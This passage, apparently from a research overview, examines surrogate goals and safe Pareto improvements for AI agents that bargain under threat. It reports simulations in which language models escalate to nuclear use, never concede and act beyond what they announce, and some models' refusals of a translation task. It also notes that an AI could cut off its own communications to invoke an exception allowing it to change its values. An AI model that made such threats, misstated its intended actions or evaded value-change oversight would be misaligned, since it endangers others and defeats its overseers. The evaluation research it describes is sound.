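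The difficulty for AI developers is knowing which decisions count as bargaining commitments. An explicit instruction to demand 60% clearly does. Rewarding a model in training for holding out, or choosing the toughest of several models, could have the same effect. Developers may do either long before they think about surrogate goals. The Center has not yet worked out which of these decisions developers would have to leave to a successor that already has a surrogate goal.

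An agent can adopt a surrogate goal early and still follow the advice to avoid hasty commitments, because the goal doesn't fix what the agent will demand. The agent can still study its counterparts before it decides. The bigger drawback for developers is that they lose some control, since they have to let the agent make bargaining decisions that they might have wanted to make themselves.

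## Building and testing these measures in AI systems

Surrogate goals and fallback deals work only if an AI agent responds to threats dependably. Designers therefore need to know how language models respond to threats by default, and whether they can change a model's response to one kind of threat without affecting the rest of its behaviour.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a simulation called Project Kahn. The study followed one from 2024 by Rivera and colleagues, in which several older models escalated simpler conflicts. Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's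 move, announced what it would do and then chose what it actually did. It couldn't see what its opponent was choosing. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts and displays | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
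| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

These threats usually failed. By the main text's count, opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those at or above the level of tactical use. More often they escalated in return. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all choices.

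Payne measured follow-through by comparing what the models announced with what they did. The two matched about 70% of the time on average, but when they differed, the models had often done more than they announced. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went beyond what it had announced. In those cases, a target that planned for the announced harm would have underestimated the loss.

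The models' restraint also depended on the situation. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 in the open-ended games to 900 in those with a deadline, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. Still, a developer who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have greatly underestimated how far it could escalate.

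Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more severe one without the opponent's knowledge. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because an accident escalated a severe but more limited choice. Gemini deliberately started the only other all-out nuclear war.

The design probably encouraged conflict. Every game had a winner, which gave the models little reason to concede. Some prompts also stated that a model led a declining power or that its opportunity might not come again. The games are good evidence that these models will make and carry out extreme threats under pressure, but 21 games can't show how often models would do so in ordinary bargaining.

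Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested more models under less pressure. They asked eight models for advice in 151 situations written by experts on international relations. By varying the country and adding sentences about the danger, they turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In 76 of the situations, a nuclear-armed country faced a crisis, and the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8% to 22% of the answers recommended a nuclear threat, but fewer than 2% recommended nuclear use.

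In Project Kahn, by contrast, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. The models had more opportunities to use them there, which explains only part of the difference. An average game had about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of involving nuclear use, about 47% of games would have included it. The rest probably comes from the pressure of a continuing contest and from the way Payne set up the games.

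Multiple-choice questions can also hide a willingness to compromise. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. On questions about whether to cooperate on arms control, the models chose that option in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. These models may be more open to conditional agreements than the main results suggest.

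### Sensitivity to names and wording

Token games and new instructions for delegates are safe only if agents play games with the same structure in the same way. Some results from Jensen and colleagues give reason to doubt that language models do. The model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical situations.

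This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a country's name gives information about its policies. In a small sample the researchers reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The order of the options has no strategic meaning, but it sometimes affected the answers too. In the arms control questions, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second of two options 65% of the time, although the researchers had randomised the order. If two such models played a token game, the result might depend on which move the rules listed first. The order mattered much less in the crisis questions, where the models chose each of the five positions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time.

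The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A counterpart that simulated such a model once would learn little about what it would do next time. Because the answers vary, a surrogate goal has to reproduce the probability that the model gives in, and a single matching answer is weak evidence that the goal does so.

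### Giving a language model a surrogate goal

In the April 2026 experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to default threats. They used 101 scenarios drafted by GPT-4, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo demands that David, a restaurant owner, pay for a listing in its directory. The default threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. The surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of ScamCo's own money.

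Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, to check that the models hadn't started giving in to every threat. The models could only give in or refuse. The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how likely each model was to give in.

The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and gave examples of surrogate threats, default threats and messages that weren't threats.

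The second method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer each surrogate threat as a model had answered the matching default threat. If the model had given in to the default threat 2 times out of 10, about 2 in 10 of the training answers to the surrogate threat also gave in. They trained on 69 scenarios and tested on the other 32. GPT-3.5 learned better from its own answers than from those of GPT-4, a more capable model.

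The third method split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation:

1. **Detect.** The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat.
2. **Translate.** If it does, the model rewrites it as the matching default threat. ScamCo's threat to burn money becomes a threat to spread rumours.
3. **Respond.** The model reads the rewritten message and decides whether to give in.

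The last conversation doesn't mention surrogate goals or burning money, so the threat looks like the default one to the model. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the model's chance of giving in would therefore be exactly the same as for the default threat. It might refuse more often if it were told that the threat was harmless. The researchers also tried fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to do the translation.

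### Results of the experiment

| | Simple prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between responses to surrogate and default threats | Much worse | Best | Close second |
| Responses to default threats | Changed noticeably | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied by model | Generally no more than before | No more than before |
| Change in behaviour when nobody made a threat | Just over 5%, or more than 10% without written reasoning | About 9% | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
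| Scores on tests of general ability | Much lower for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

To measure the match in the first row, Oesterheld and colleagues compared the chance of giving in to each surrogate threat with the original chance of giving in to the matching default threat, then averaged the squared differences. With only 20 answers per threat, random variation alone can produce a large gap. If a model's true chance of giving in to each threat were 50%, the two measured rates would still typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this, which is why some estimates are slightly below zero.

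The fourth row comes from 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat. Some were deliberately confusing, such as one in which a bush fire was "threatening" a house full of cash. The three-step method did best because a message that contains no surrogate threat goes straight to the ordinary model. A fine-tuned model handles every message, so its training can also affect how it responds when there is no surrogate threat.

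The simple prompt also had side effects on unrelated tasks. It made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on some tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more questions. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality.

The researchers favour the three-step method overall. It matched the default responses almost as well as fine-tuning and interfered less with everything else.

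### How close the match has to be

Even a small difference between how often an agent gives in to surrogate threats and how often it gives in to ordinary ones could affect which kind a threatener chooses. In the earlier warehouse example, Bob's agent gave in to 60% of threats, and carrying out a threat would cost Alice $11,000 for sabotage or $10,000 for burning money, the surrogate. If the agent gave in to surrogate threats 59% of the time, Alice would gain nothing by switching to them. If it gave in 57% of the time, Bob would have to lower her cost of carrying out the surrogate threat to about $8,100 to keep her from preferring sabotage. If it gave in 63% of the time, Bob would pay her an extra $900 per threat on average.

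An error of three percentage points would be a good result by the experiment's standards. It corresponds to an average squared difference of about 0.001, the figure Oesterheld and colleagues use to explain their scale. Bob could allow for an error of that size by making the surrogate threat cheaper, but only if he knew the error's direction.

The detection step needs particular care. If it missed one surrogate threat in ten and the model then dismissed those threats as pointless, the agent would give in to 54% of surrogate threats instead of 60%. The cost ratio would then have to be nearly 2, as with Alice's 10% doubt about the surrogate goal earlier.

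### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. More capable models might follow the simple prompt much better, which would make the more elaborate methods less important.

The researchers also partly shaped the default behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, so there was nothing for a surrogate goal to reproduce. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to default ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that in human writing, someone who makes an odd threat usually has a reason to think it will work, so a model may assume the same. They rewrote the prompts to produce more varied responses and told the models not to give in to pointless threats. Without that instruction, an agent that gave in to any threat would be easy to exploit.

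GPT-3.5 often refused to translate surrogate threats, so the three-step method produced usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. Those 55 may not be typical of the rest, and the researchers greyed out the results in their charts.

The task was also easier than real bargaining because David could only give in or refuse. If he could call the police or make a counteroffer instead, the system would need a further step to translate his response back to the original situation.

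The experiment's largest gap is that no threatener took part. Each scenario supplied both threats ready-made and at the same cost, so the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to threatening it. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. For instance, a second model could inspect how the first works and then choose which threat to make.

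The three-step method might have an advantage in such a test. The code that passes messages between the steps can be short and readable, unlike the billions of numbers inside a fine-tuned model, so a threatener might find it easier to check. But the owner could also remove that code more easily, so the threatener would need proof that the code would still be running when the threat arrived.

### How developers could rule these measures out by accident

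GPT-3.5's refusals may have come from ordinary safety training, because translating a surrogate threat means writing out a harmful one, which developers often train models not to do. If so, this training made the model worse at protecting its user from threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about similar accidents on a larger scale. Developers might leave an AI system unable to use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) at all. This can result from a rule that looks sensible, such as the ban mentioned earlier on an AI changing its own values without human approval. Developers might also remove other agents' reasons for agreeing to an SPI, which is mostly a problem of timing and incentives.

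One good reason for such a ban is that developers can't yet reliably tell whether a change in a model's values is safe, and a change that goes wrong may be hard to detect or undo. Another is that a rule without exceptions is easier to check. The Center thinks its proposed exception, for surrogate goals adopted when the AI can't reach anyone, would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, because an AI that wanted to use the exception, or an enemy that wanted to tamper with the AI's values, could cut off the AI's communications.

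The exception would be useful only if the AI was out of contact, faced a serious threat and didn't already have a surrogate goal. But the risk of misuse would last as long as the exception did. Developers could get much of the benefit by approving a surrogate goal in advance, while they could still test it. They would have to anticipate how threats might harm other agents, which is difficult, but an AI choosing a new goal during a crisis would have to do the same with less time.

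Developers could also leave the AI's values alone and change only how it responds to surrogate threats. The three-step method does roughly this, since it changes only what the model reads before responding. A ban on changing values could explicitly allow such a system, if developers thought to mention it in the ban.

If developers forbade an AI to bind itself without approval, it couldn't rashly lock in a demand, but it also couldn't offer a fallback deal to an agent it met unexpectedly. Developers could instead forbid irreversible demands while allowing conditional offers that leave the AI's demands unchanged.

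The Center plans to compile scenarios like these into a checklist for AI systems and the people who supervise them. It also plans to ask technical staff at AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort, for instance by including good explanations of them in training data. It accepts that a checklist may not help much if most of the danger comes from commitment races, which are hard for any single developer to stop.

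### Planned evaluations and early work

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda also includes tests of whether current models would make these mistakes themselves. Two of the planned tests look at what models do:

- Do they make or recommend commitments that could rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for one?
- Do they fail to suggest or use an SPI when it would clearly help?

The other four look at how models think:

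- Do they misunderstand what an SPI is, even after reading a definition?
- Do they make clear errors in reasoning about one, for example about how other parties would respond?
- Are they too confident about questions that experts still dispute?
- Do they make a high-stakes decision without looking into such arrangements, despite having the time and the tools to do so?

The Center intends to count only unambiguous failures, because turning down an SPI is sometimes reasonable. For example, a model might correctly expect its counterpart to demand more once conflict became less harmful. Training models to avoid every commitment that looks risky could also delay commitments that would have made an SPI possible.

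The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that can delegate decisions to subagents. Later tests might use existing simulations, including Project Kahn. Payne's version would need changes first, because its options don't include a substitute for war, such as agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war. Adding such an option would show whether models that never made a concession would still accept a less destructive way to settle the dispute.

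More realistic tests matter because a model's answer to a written scenario may differ from what it does as an agent with tools, memory and a continuing task. The Center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and doesn't know how well results from current models will apply to later ones. If it learns little from the tests, it plans to put more effort into theory and into preparing AI systems to help with the research.

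This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on initial tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, a guide for possible collaborators, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he thinks the tests should proceed, what to try next and roughly which behaviours are unambiguously bad.

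The Center is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about SPIs, partly to decide which research tasks to give them. The tasks include finding errors in theoretical claims and telling strong objections from weak ones. In April 2026, its researchers had the impression that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of background material. Newer models may already do better. By default, the Center will keep the benchmark private, because AI companies could use it to train models in conceptual reasoning more generally.

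Progress has been slow mainly because few people work on the agenda. Only one of the Center's eight summer fellows in 2026 was studying SPIs, and the Center scheduled a four-week online course for August to help find more researchers.
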